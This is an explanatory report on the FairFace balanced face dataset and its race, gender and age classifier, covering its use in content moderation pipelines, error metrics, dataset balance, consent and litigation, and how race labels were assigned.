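# Balanced face datasets, race and gender classifiers, and their use in content moderation

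## Face attribute classifiers and their place in content moderation

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) introduced a dataset of 108,501 face photographs labeled by race, gender and age, and a classifier trained on them to predict the same labels for new photographs. Both are also called FairFace. Public face datasets at the time consisted mostly of White faces, and software trained on them made more mistakes on everyone else. Kärkkäinen and Joo gathered images until seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) had roughly equal numbers, which makes the dataset balanced.

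The FairFace model is a face attribute classifier, a program that assigns a face image to categories such as race, gender or age group without identifying the person. Developers train such a model by giving it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Paid online workers chose the FairFace dataset's labels by looking at each picture, so the labels record perceived race, gender and age rather than what the person reports. A woman who considers herself Latina may be labelled White, and the model will then learn from her picture as an example of a White face.

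Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform keeps, restricts or removes, and some of its rules depend on who appears in a picture. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy for Facebook and Instagram restricts some images of female breasts that include the nipple, so a person or a system has to judge whether the breast is female. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also removes sexual imagery by default, partly to keep out underage content, so apparent age matters too. Race matters for hate speech because the same caption may be harmless over one person's face and hateful over another's.

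The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the company's nudity policy "requires reviewers to make rapid and subjective assessments of sex and gender" and called this impractical at scale, B&T reported. A classifier makes the assessment faster but no less subjective, since it was trained on onlookers' guesses.

### From photograph to label

Before the FairFace model can classify faces, software has to find them in the photograph. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the face detector in dlib, a free software library, which returns a box around each face. dlib then crops each face with a small margin and aligns it, rotating and scaling the crop so that the eyes and mouth land in about the same place every time. ResNet-34, a neural network with 34 layers of adjustable numbers, turns the pixels of each crop into one raw output per category.

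According to Kärkkäinen and Joo's code page, their model gives each face 18 scores, covering seven races, two genders and nine age bands from 0–2 to 70 and over. A second version merges the races into four. The standard softmax formula converts raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 by raising the constant *e* to the power of each output and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, raw outputs of 2.0 for male and 0.5 for female give powers of 7.39 and 1.65, and scores of 0.82 and 0.18. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

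Because the scores within each attribute add up to 1, the model cannot output "none of these". It will label a Pacific Islander as one of the seven races on its list, although Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped that group for lack of pictures. A score of 0.82 can be read as an 82% chance of being right only if someone has checked that faces with that score are labeled correctly 82% of the time.

Face detectors deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent 7,476 images of adults from the FairFace dataset to commercial gender classifiers. Microsoft's service found no face in about 19% of them, and it missed men more often than women. It classified gender correctly for 97.5% of the faces it found, but for only 80.6% of all the faces when misses were counted as errors. A moderation system that relies on a face label gets no label when the detector misses a face,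 so its designers have to decide how to handle those images.

Face attribute classifiers don't identify people. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), testimony to the US Congress for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Romine separated face detection (finding a face) from face analysis (estimating gender, age or emotion) and face recognition (determining whose face it is). Recognition compares a face with stored images, either a single photo (verification, or one-to-one matching, as when someone unlocks a phone) or a whole database (identification). MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, makes the same distinction and notes that biometrics has a long history of best practices and international standards. A false positive in face recognition means that the software wrongly matched two different people, an error that has no counterpart in attribute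 classification.

The shared name causes some confusion, but the FairFace Challenge at the ECCV 2020 computer vision conference was a separate project on bias in one-to-one face verification, described in *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020).

### One image through a moderation pipeline

A moderation pipeline is the sequence of automatic checks, thresholds and human reviews that determines what happens to a piece of content. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how automated classifiers determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human.

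Meta's nudity rule allows photographs of mastectomy scars on Facebook, sometimes behind a warning screen, but software may have difficulty telling them apart from pictures the rule forbids.

One automatic check compares the upload with known material. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes acting on any new post that matches, or nearly matches, content already found to break the rules. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which serve the same purpose for child sexual abuse material. The scar photograph is new and doesn't match any known material.

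Classifiers are applied next. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The prediction is a signal, the general word for any value that one part of a pipeline passes to another as input to a decision. A threshold is the score above which a classifier's output triggers an action, and one classifier can have several. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pipeline removes a picture when its nudity score exceeds 0.8 and sends it to a person when the score falls between 0.5 and 0.8. The scar photograph would go to a person if it scored 0.7 but be removed immediately if it scored 0.85.

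Companies change thresholds for reasons other than accuracy. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Such a change would alter the outcome for thousands of posts even if the classifiers stayed the same.

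Pictures sent to human review join a queue, which Meta ranks by severity, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break a rule (Meta, 2024). A scar photograph with few views may therefore wait longer. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge get the harder cases and can refer them to policy specialists. Their decisions also become training data, which is useful except when the reviewers are wrong, because the classifier then learns their mistakes.

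If the photograph comes down, the woman receives a notification and can request another review if the decision is eligible, according to Meta's *Appealed content* (2022). Meta may then restore the post. In the European Union she can also appeal to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than half of platforms' decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity where it received and reviewed the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). People mostly appeal when they feel wronged, so this figure doesn't estimate how often platforms get nudity wrong, but it does show that many bad decisions are still uncorrected when they reach this last stage.

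People are doing less of this work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests, while people keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI already does much of the moderation for its image generator with a single model, which reasons about text and images together and checks both what users supply and what the generator produces. Such a system may not produce separate labels for face attributes. In that case, apparent age or gender can still influence its decisions, but engineers have no value to inspect or switch off.

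### Counting the errors

To illustrate the terms for errors, suppose the pipeline checks 10,000 images, of which 100 break the nudity rule. The base rate, meaning the share of checked images that break the rule, is 1%. The classifier scores 60 of the harmful images above 0.8, 30 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 10 lower. Of the 9,900 harmless images, it scores 99 above 0.8, 396 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 9,405 lower.

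| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless images flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| False positive rate: share of harmless images wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
| False negative rate: share of harmful images missed | 10% | 40% |
| Recall: share of harmful images flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Precision: share of flagged images that are truly harmful | 90 of 585, or 15% | 60 of 159, or 38% |

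Recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful content through, and no setting avoids this trade-off. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for developers, recommends a higher threshold when false positives are the more serious error and a lower one when false negatives are.

A classifier with a 5% false positive rate can still have low precision. When harmless images outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, 85% of the images it flags are harmless. If only 0.1% of images are harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 9 harmful images and about 500 harmless ones in every 10,000, a precision under 2%.

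Real base rates are that low. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It also gives a precision of around 91% for enforcement on Facebook across all policies. The two figures measure different things and can be combined only roughly, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a filter that caught 60% of harmful images could wrongly flag only about 6 harmless images in every 100,000 and still reach 91% precision.

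AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, a random harmful image lands in a higher score band than a random harmless one 87.9% of the time, and the two land in the same band 11.3% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives 0.879 + 0.0565, or about 0.94. So a classifier can have an AUROC this high and a precision of 15%. Google recommends AUROC for comparing models when the dataset is roughly balanced, but moderation traffic is far from balanced.

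Recall is the hardest of these to measure in practice, because it requires knowing how many harmful items got through. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI got around this by running prompts designed to elicit prohibited images. An automated grader classified 685 of the results as violations. The model that checks images caught 598 of them, a recall of 87.3%. Adding the check on the text prompt raised the total to 658, or 96.1%. A second layer cannot lower recall, but it adds false positives, which the test did not count.

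### Where a face attribute enters

A pipeline can use a face attribute as an input feature for another classifier, which combines it with other evidence to compute a score. *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020) describes the winning entry in a 2020 competition on hateful memes, which used race and gender labels from the FairFace model in this way. Because the second classifier also uses the caption and the rest of the picture, a wrong label does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. But when a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell how much the label contributed.

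A face attribute used as a switch selects which rule applies. A picture of someone in underwear might pass the rule for adults but fail the stricter one for minors, and a classifier that estimates whether a person looks under 18 can choose between the two. A labelling error then applies the wrong rule, so an adult mistaken for 17 loses a legitimate picture and a 15-year-old mistaken for 20 loses protection. Since failing to protect a minor is far worse, a designer can apply the stricter rule to anyone whose score for being under 18 is at least, say, 20%. The FairFace model is poorly suited to this as it stands because its age bands include 10–19 and 20–29, with no boundary at 18.

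The attribute can also be used to audit a filter without affecting any post. An auditor runs the filter on pictures, sorts the results by group (people who share a race, gender or age label, or a combination of these) and compares the error rates. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three filters for "not safe for work" content on harmless photographs of people. In one dataset, the worst filter wrongly flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. The other two also flagged women more often, but by much smaller margins. Human annotators had labeled gender as they perceived it. An auditor without such labels could generate them with the FairFace model, but its errors would then be mixed with the filter's.

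The FairFace dataset is better suited to measurement than the model, because its labels already exist. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses it to audit vision-language models, which take images and text and return text or scores, for bias about healthcare professionals. However, *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), which tests how well such models label faces, merged the dataset's nine age bands into five and found it uneven across the resulting race and age groups. Auditors who split error rates by both race and age should therefore first count the images in each combined group.

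## Collecting a racially balanced set of face images

Most of the imbalance in a face dataset comes from where its makers looked for pictures. Before FairFace, researchers usually used sources where faces already had names or descriptions attached, such as celebrity photographs, newspapers, official portraits and web searches. This saves work, but each source skews the dataset differently. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that politicians may be older than the general public and actors more attractive. Professional photographers also take most of the pictures of both groups, in a narrow range of settings. A web search for "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces, or celebrities who fit the words.

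Kärkkäinen and Joo measured the skew in race. If a dataset already had race labels they used its published figures, and otherwise they annotated 3,000 randomly chosen faces from it. The skew towards White faces was strongest in datasets built from celebrities or politicians. Gender was closer to even, with men making up between 40% and 60% of most sets. Their comparison includes these five:

| Dataset | Faces | Source | Race labels | Balanced by race? |
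|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,000 | Official profiles of politicians | None (skin colour instead) | Not rated |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | Newspapers | Four groups | No |
| CelebA | 200,000 | Celebrities, newspapers | None | No |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | Two older face datasets, web | Four groups | Yes |
| FairFace | 108,501 | Mostly Flickr, some Twitter, newspapers and web | Seven groups | Yes |

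CelebA is by far the largest set, but it has no race labels, so researchers must add them before they can compare error rates by race. The Pilot Parliaments set is tiny because researchers built it to test commercial gender classifiers, not to train new ones. The controlled lighting in its portraits makes skin colour easier to measure but also makes them unlike the snapshots people post online.

Whether UTKFace is racially balanced depends on which groups one counts. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained gender classifiers on a portion of it that was 30% White, 27% Black, 24% Indian and 20% Asian. That is fairly even, but UTKFace has no Latino group, and it merges Middle Eastern faces with White ones and Southeast Asian faces with East Asian ones.

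Adding labels to an old dataset doesn't balance it either. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) describes new gender and ethnicity labels for 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a common benchmark for face detectors. The labels let researchers measure a detector's errors by group, but White people still dominate the images. Changing the mix requires adding or removing images.

### Sampling by country

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, released in 2014. Flickr is a photo-sharing site, so its pictures show ordinary people as well as famous ones. The two researchers ran a face detector over the images without first filtering them by keyword or fame.

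Kärkkäinen and Joo next drew a small random sample of 7,125 faces from the whole collection, regardless of country. Labels for these faces let them estimate the racial makeup of the faces in each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from there.

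Photographs are sampled by country to reduce the cost of labelling, since people must be paid to look at each face and judge its race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the faces in American photographs and 80% of those in Vietnamese photographs are Southeast Asian. Finding 10,000 Southeast Asian faces would then require labelling 500,000 faces from American photographs or 12,500 from Vietnamese ones.

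However, the later rounds supplied mostly non-White faces and left out the United States and Europe, so the FairFace dataset probably contains fewer Black Americans and British Indians than it would if every country had contributed to every group. An American platform that wants to know how the FairFace model performs on its own users can't assume that Black faces from other countries are a good substitute for Black American faces. The country estimates must also have been rough, since 7,125 faces spread over 100 countries would come to about 70 each.

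Kärkkäinen and Joo set the minimum face size at 50 by 50 pixels, smaller than in other datasets. They found that people could still recognise race, gender and age at that size, and argue that such images can make a classifier more robust to poor-quality pictures. That seems sensible for moderation, where many faces are small or blurry. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the released images are all 224 by 224 pixels, so software must have enlarged the smallest faces considerably.

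They also kept only photographs under two kinds of Creative Commons licence, Attribution and Share Alike. Copyright holders use these standard public licences to let anyone reuse their work, including commercially, and make altered copies such as face crops.

Kärkkäinen and Joo also dropped the Native American and Pacific Islander categories, and discarded any face that two rounds of paid workers couldn't agree on. The dataset therefore leans towards people whose race, gender and age are easy for strangers to judge, but a moderation system will also have to handle faces that aren't.

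### Balance on one attribute and on every combination

A set of face images is jointly balanced on race and gender if each combination of the two has the same number of images. Balancing race and gender separately does not guarantee this. For example, a set of 400 photographs could be half White people and half Black people, and half women and half men, but consist of 180 White men, 20 White women, 20 Black men and 180 Black women. On that set, a classifier could do well at guessing gender from skin colour alone. A jointly balanced set would have 100 photographs in each combination.

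Anyone can check the FairFace dataset for this, or at least most of it. Kärkkäinen and Joo released only the training and validation images, which come to 97,698 of the 108,501. Krishnan and colleagues published the counts for both parts by race and gender. Added together, they give:

| Group | Women | Men | Total | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,789 | 9,823 | 18,612 | 47% |
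| Latino | 7,545 | 7,445 | 14,990 | 50% |
| East Asian | 6,914 | 6,923 | 13,837 | 50% |
| Indian | 6,672 | 7,163 | 13,835 | 48% |
| Black | 6,894 | 6,895 | 13,789 | 50% |
| Southeast Asian | 5,863 | 6,347 | 12,210 | 48% |
| Middle Eastern | 3,243 | 7,182 | 10,425 | 31% |
| All | 45,920 | 51,778 | 97,698 | 47% |

An even split would put about 13,960 faces in each of the seven race groups. Four groups are within 8% of that number, but there are 1.8 times as many White faces as Middle Eastern ones. Gender is nearly even within every group except the Middle Eastern one. Middle Eastern women are the smallest combination of race and gender in the table, with a third as many images as White men. This imbalance isn't visible in the overall figure of 47% women.

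The shortage of Middle Eastern women may come from the web rather than from the sampling procedure. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines a huge collection of captioned web images, using the FairFace model and a separate tool, DeepFace, to label the faces. The only imbalance between race and gender that both tools found was too few Middle Eastern women. The FairFace model's result is weak evidence because the model was trained on few such women and might mislabel them, but DeepFace's agreement makes the finding more believable.

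The balance is much worse for age. Seven races, two genders and nine age bands make 126 combinations, and *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) reports only 842 images in the smallest age band. Divided among 14 combinations of race and gender, that is an average of 60 images each. The researchers limited every combination to 640 images to reduce the imbalance, but this doesn't add images to the small groups.

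There is also no natural limit to the number of attributes a dataset could balance. Adding three yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses, a beard and an outdoor setting, would turn the 126 combinations into 1,008, with fewer than 100 released images for each even if they were spread evenly. Kärkkäinen and Joo accept that balancing every combination is infeasible outside a laboratory, and they describe their dataset as mitigating the bias of earlier ones, not removing it.

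Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, merged FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into a dataset called BalancedFace, aiming for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They measure a dataset's evenness by dividing the size of its smallest combination by the size of its largest, so a perfectly balanced dataset scores 1. On race and gender alone, the released FairFace images would score 3,243 / 9,823, or 0.33.

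Their audit lists Southeast Asians among the groups missing from the older datasets, although FairFace has 12,210 Southeast Asian faces. According to the abstract, all the images are real and unedited, but the method uses "sampling and augmentation techniques" to even out the groups. Augmentation normally means adding altered copies of existing pictures, such as mirror images, which can equalise the counts without adding any new people.

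### A photographer's licence is not the subject's agreement

If a photo is posted on Flickr under an Attribution licence, a researcher can crop out a face, label it "Latino, female, 30–39" and publish it without infringing the photographer's copyright, but the person pictured may never have been asked. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many dataset developers wrongly assume that Creative Commons licences settle such privacy concerns. The gap between copyright permission and the subject's consent is widest for children, including the babies in the FairFace dataset.

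IBM also drew on YFCC-100M for its Diversity in Faces dataset, taking about a million faces and adding "facial coding schemes", which are sets of measurements of each face. Much like Kärkkäinen and Joo, IBM aimed to help researchers reduce racial and other biases in face recognition. The dataset led to a proposed class action in January 2020, which accused IBM of violating Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a state law on the handling of face scans and similar data. According to *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the suit alleged that IBM had collected, stored and shared scans of more than one million people.

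The complaint, *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation*, sought $5,000 for each wilful violation and estimated the class at over 10,000 people. Even one such violation per person would have cost IBM more than $50 million.

Companies that had only obtained the dataset were also sued. Two men who had uploaded photographs to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 sued Amazon and Microsoft, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Both companies had downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products work better on diverse faces, and neither used it afterwards, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). A judge ruled for both companies in October 2022. The parties agreed to end the suits against IBM and FaceFirst, a face recognition company, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means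 for Biometric Technologies*.

Google's case lasted longest. A court dismissed it in March 2024, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google then settled. None of the five cases went to trial, so they offer little guidance on whether a licence from the photographer is enough, but they show that a company can spend years in litigation over a dataset it downloaded to check for bias.

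### Datasets built on consent

The alternative is to ask people for consent and pay them for their images. Meta did this for Casual Conversations v2. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Outside vendors collected the videos. Participants stated their own age, gender, language and disability status, could leave any of these blank, and may withdraw their data at any time.

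The participants did not report their race. Porgali and colleagues regard race as a social construct that is problematic to use for sorting people, so trained annotators rated apparent skin tone instead. The dataset can therefore be used to check a classifier's gender and age outputs but not its race output. Meta's summary page, *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), allows users to evaluate models on the labels provided but prohibits training on some of them, including age and gender.

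The dataset was also unbalanced, even though its participants had consented. The participants in India included far more men than women and had a median age of 25, compared with 34 in the United States. Most people in the dataset were under 40, and they mostly recorded themselves indoors. None were from Africa or Europe.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants signed consent forms and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. They could submit old photographs of themselves as well as new ones. Median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage.

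Sony has been unusually open about the cost of its dataset. It bought 28,703 images from three vendors for nearly $308,500 and kept just over a third of them, so each usable image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added some $450,000, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 an image, a dataset as large as FairFace would cost more than $3 million before these additional expenses.

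Many of the rejected images failed on quality, but Sony discarded 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms and another 3,848 because of signs that the sender was not the person in the picture. Reviewers then searched online for 400 people chosen at random from those who remained, found 14 of them (3.5%), and removed them too. If the unchecked people resembled the sample, a few dozen in the dataset may never have agreed to be included, though an online match doesn't prove fraud, since people post their own photographs. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay made cheating more tempting, particularly the higher rates that vendors offered for groups that were hard to recruit.

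FHIBE also missed its balance targets. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but young people and people of African and Asian ancestry ended up over-represented. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois, under whose law the Diversity in Faces plaintiffs sued. When the images are grouped by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, the median group has nine images, far too few to estimate an error rate.

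The images are also less varied than scraped ones, because people usually stand near the middle of the frame and close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which is higher for more diverse sets of images. FHIBE scored 70 and Casual Conversations v2 scored 42, while three web-scraped datasets scored from 86 to 151. Models did better on FHIBE than on scraped images in many tasks, so a system that does well on FHIBE may do worse on messy uploads.

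For someone building a moderation pipeline, FHIBE's terms of use matter more than the points above. Hutiri and Hoag state that users may not train models on FHIBE, except to detect or reduce bias, and may not use it to evaluate tools that perform biometric categorisation. The second restriction appears to cover the FairFace model's race and gender labels. Developers can still use FHIBE to test the face detector that runs before the classifier. FHIBE and Casual Conversations v2 also contain only adults, so neither can be used to test whether a system recognises a child as a child.

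Participants can withdraw, in which case Sony commits to removing their images, issuing a new version of the dataset and telling every user to delete the old one. Sony can contact every user only because they must register before downloading. Withdrawal doesn't affect models or publications already made with the images.

### Synthetic faces as a substitute

Generated faces seem to avoid both the cost and the consent problem, since a developer can generate 1,000 images for every combination of race, gender and age. *SynthFaces* (2026) presents a dataset built this way, with equal numbers of images per label. Models trained on it performed more evenly across groups in face recognition, personalised image generation and answering questions about people's demographics.

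The generator still had to learn from real faces, however. *SynthFaces* acknowledges that combinations that were rare in the generator's training data may come out less realistic or less varied. A thousand pictures of a rare group can therefore contain less information than a thousand of a common one. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes a simpler generator whose output likewise reproduced the demographic mix of its training photographs. The researchers sorted the results with the FairFace model to assemble a balanced sample.

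Sorting images this way introduces the classifier's errors. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of bias in generated faces, also used the FairFace model for labelling and found it substantially less accurate on Latino and Indian faces than on other groups. If a developer uses it to count synthetic faces, the totals for those two groups will be less reliable than the others.

Training on synthetic faces alone also gives lower accuracy and less diversity than training on real images, according to earlier experiments summarised in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026). The paper notes that gains in fairness may disappear on real footage. *SynthFaces* proposes mixing real and synthetic images as a next step. This seems more promising, with synthetic images added to groups that have few real ones, such as Middle Eastern women, provided that the test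 set consists of real photographs.

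## Assigning race, gender and age labels to faces

Before anyone can label photographs to train a face classifier, someone has to choose the labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with a list from the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American and Latino. They divided Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and separated Middle Eastern from White, because they thought these groups "look clearly distinct". They then dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they had too few pictures of them, which left seven races.

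Of the race categories in FairFace, Latino fits worst. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) describes how a 1977 US government directive listed Hispanics alongside Black and White people, and how a 1997 revision made Hispanic or Latino an ethnic group, so that a person could be both Black and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo also distinguish race (physical traits) from ethnicity (cultural similarities), and note that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be Latino by ethnicity. They still count Latino as a race because they think onlookers can judge it from the face. A Peruvian whose grandparents came from Japan therefore has to be labelled either Latino or East Asian, depending on how onlookers judge their face.

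Each face gets exactly one race, one of two genders and one of nine age bands. Each band spans ten years, except 0–2, 3–9 and 70 and over. In their 2019 preprint, Kärkkäinen and Joo wrote that race "is not a discrete concept", but their list of races has no entry for people of mixed ancestry. Another dataset, MORPH, has an "Other" label, which its makers used when they couldn't settle on a person's race from the photographs, according to Scheuerman and colleagues (2020) in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*.

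Gender labels are least reliable for children. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested commercial gender classifiers, they left out everyone under 20 because the pictures were often ambiguous. Their FairFace dataset still labels every toddler male or female, and the FairFace model learns from those labels.

### Three workers per face

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, judged each face. If at least two gave the same answer, it became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those workers couldn't agree either.

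Requiring two of three workers to agree on a label is a weaker check than it sounds. Three people picking among seven races at random would produce a matching pair 39% of the time. With only two gender options, at least two of the three workers always agree, so the rule never rejects a face on gender. If 60% of people would label a face male, a majority of three workers would label it male about 65% of the time and female about 35% of the time. In either case, the label in the dataset would look as certain as one that everybody agrees on.

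Other researchers have required more agreement or used more workers. The makers of PubFig, a dataset of celebrities, kept a label only if all three workers gave it, and the makers of 10k US Adult Faces used twelve workers per face. But most dataset makers explain their labeling far less than Kärkkäinen and Joo do. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* covers 92 image collections that face researchers had used or cited. Fifteen had a race label on each image, and the makers of only six of those explained how they had chosen or applied the labels. Thirty-three had gender labels, and the makers of only four of those explained them.

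Kärkkäinen and Joo considered their labels still noisy after the voting, so they trained a model on them, ran it over the dataset and re-checked by hand the faces where its prediction differed from the label. This finds mistakes without re-checking every face. If two workers mistakenly click "Indian" for an obviously East Asian face, the model will probably predict a different label, because it was trained on thousands of correctly labelled East Asian faces.

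Training a model on the labels and reviewing those that differ from its predictions is a poor way to find mistakes that many workers make. Khan and Fu (2021) point out in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that a good enough classifier will learn whatever rules its annotators used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Forty are slips, and sixty come from a habit that most workers share, such as calling light-skinned Latinos White. Because the model has learned the habit, its predictions might differ from the labels on 36 of the slips but only 6 of the habitual errors. Manual review fixes those 42, which leaves the dataset with fewer errors, but 54 of the remaining 58 come from the shared habit.

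Testing won't expose labeling errors if the test images were labeled the same way. Where annotators mislabeled light-skinned Latinos as White, a model that does the same will score as correct. Someone would have to check the labels against an outside source, such as the people pictured, which is hardly practical for 108,501 faces taken mostly from Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo also don't report how many labels the re-check changed, so its effect is hard to judge.

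### Race or skin tone

Some researchers avoid race labels and record skin tone instead. Software can estimate it from the pixels as the Individual Typology Angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow the colour is. Lighter skin has a higher angle. A patch of cheek with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 53°, and the same cheek in dimmer light, with L* = 60, has an ITA of 34°. On the usual cut-offs, the dimmer light moves the person from "light" to "intermediate".

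Kärkkäinen and Joo chose race over skin tone partly for this reason and because skin colour varies a lot within a group and even within one person over time. Their main argument is that race involves many features, while skin colour is a single number. When they plotted the ITA of their faces by race, it did not help distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. They also found that errors don't simply follow skin colour. Indian faces were darker than White faces on average, but Amazon's service correctly identified the gender of 95.1% of Indian women and 92.3% of White women.

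People can rate skin tone by eye too, and may allow for a shadow where the formula can't. A dermatologist devised the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, to describe how skin reacts to the sun. The newer Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the small set of politicians' portraits, labels faces by Fitzpatrick skin type. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* quotes its creators as saying that race labels are "unstable" and that skin type is "a more visually precise label". They add that default camera settings suit lighter-skinned people, which gives a physical reason to expect more errors on darker skin. Three annotators rated the faces, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. This is much more careful than a vote of three online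 workers, though it would be expensive for 100,000 faces.

Kärkkäinen and Joo are right that skin tone can't stand in for race, but it is still useful to measure. An engineer who suspects that a nudity filter fails on underexposed dark skin should sort the test images by skin tone, since a label such as "Latino" covers people of every shade. But skin tone doesn't help determine whether a caption insults the East Asian man in a picture. Kärkkäinen and Joo supplement their race labels with ITA, a measure of skin tone, which seems sensible for an audit.

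### Whether datasets agree on who is White

Khan and Fu tested whether the same racial label has the same meaning in different datasets. They used FairFace and three other face datasets that researchers use to study bias, BFW, LAOFIW and RFW. They reduced the racial categories in all four to Black, Asian, South Asian and White, and trained a separate classifier on each dataset.

Every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels on BFW faces it hadn't seen, but only 64% of the labels in the FairFace dataset. The FairFace-trained classifier fell from 86% on FairFace to an average of 81% on the other three datasets. Its drop was probably smaller because its training faces were more varied. Khan and Fu used nearly 72,000 FairFace faces, almost all of different people, while BFW has many photographs of each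 of 800 people.

They then used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the four classifiers agreed. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Label | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
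| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

The White faces in FairFace have the lowest agreement of all, at 0.44, and FairFace has the lowest figure in every row. The dataset's faces come from many countries and mostly from snapshots, often small or blurry. Either the image quality or the range of countries would make classifiers disagree more, even if the FairFace workers had applied ordinary ideas of race.

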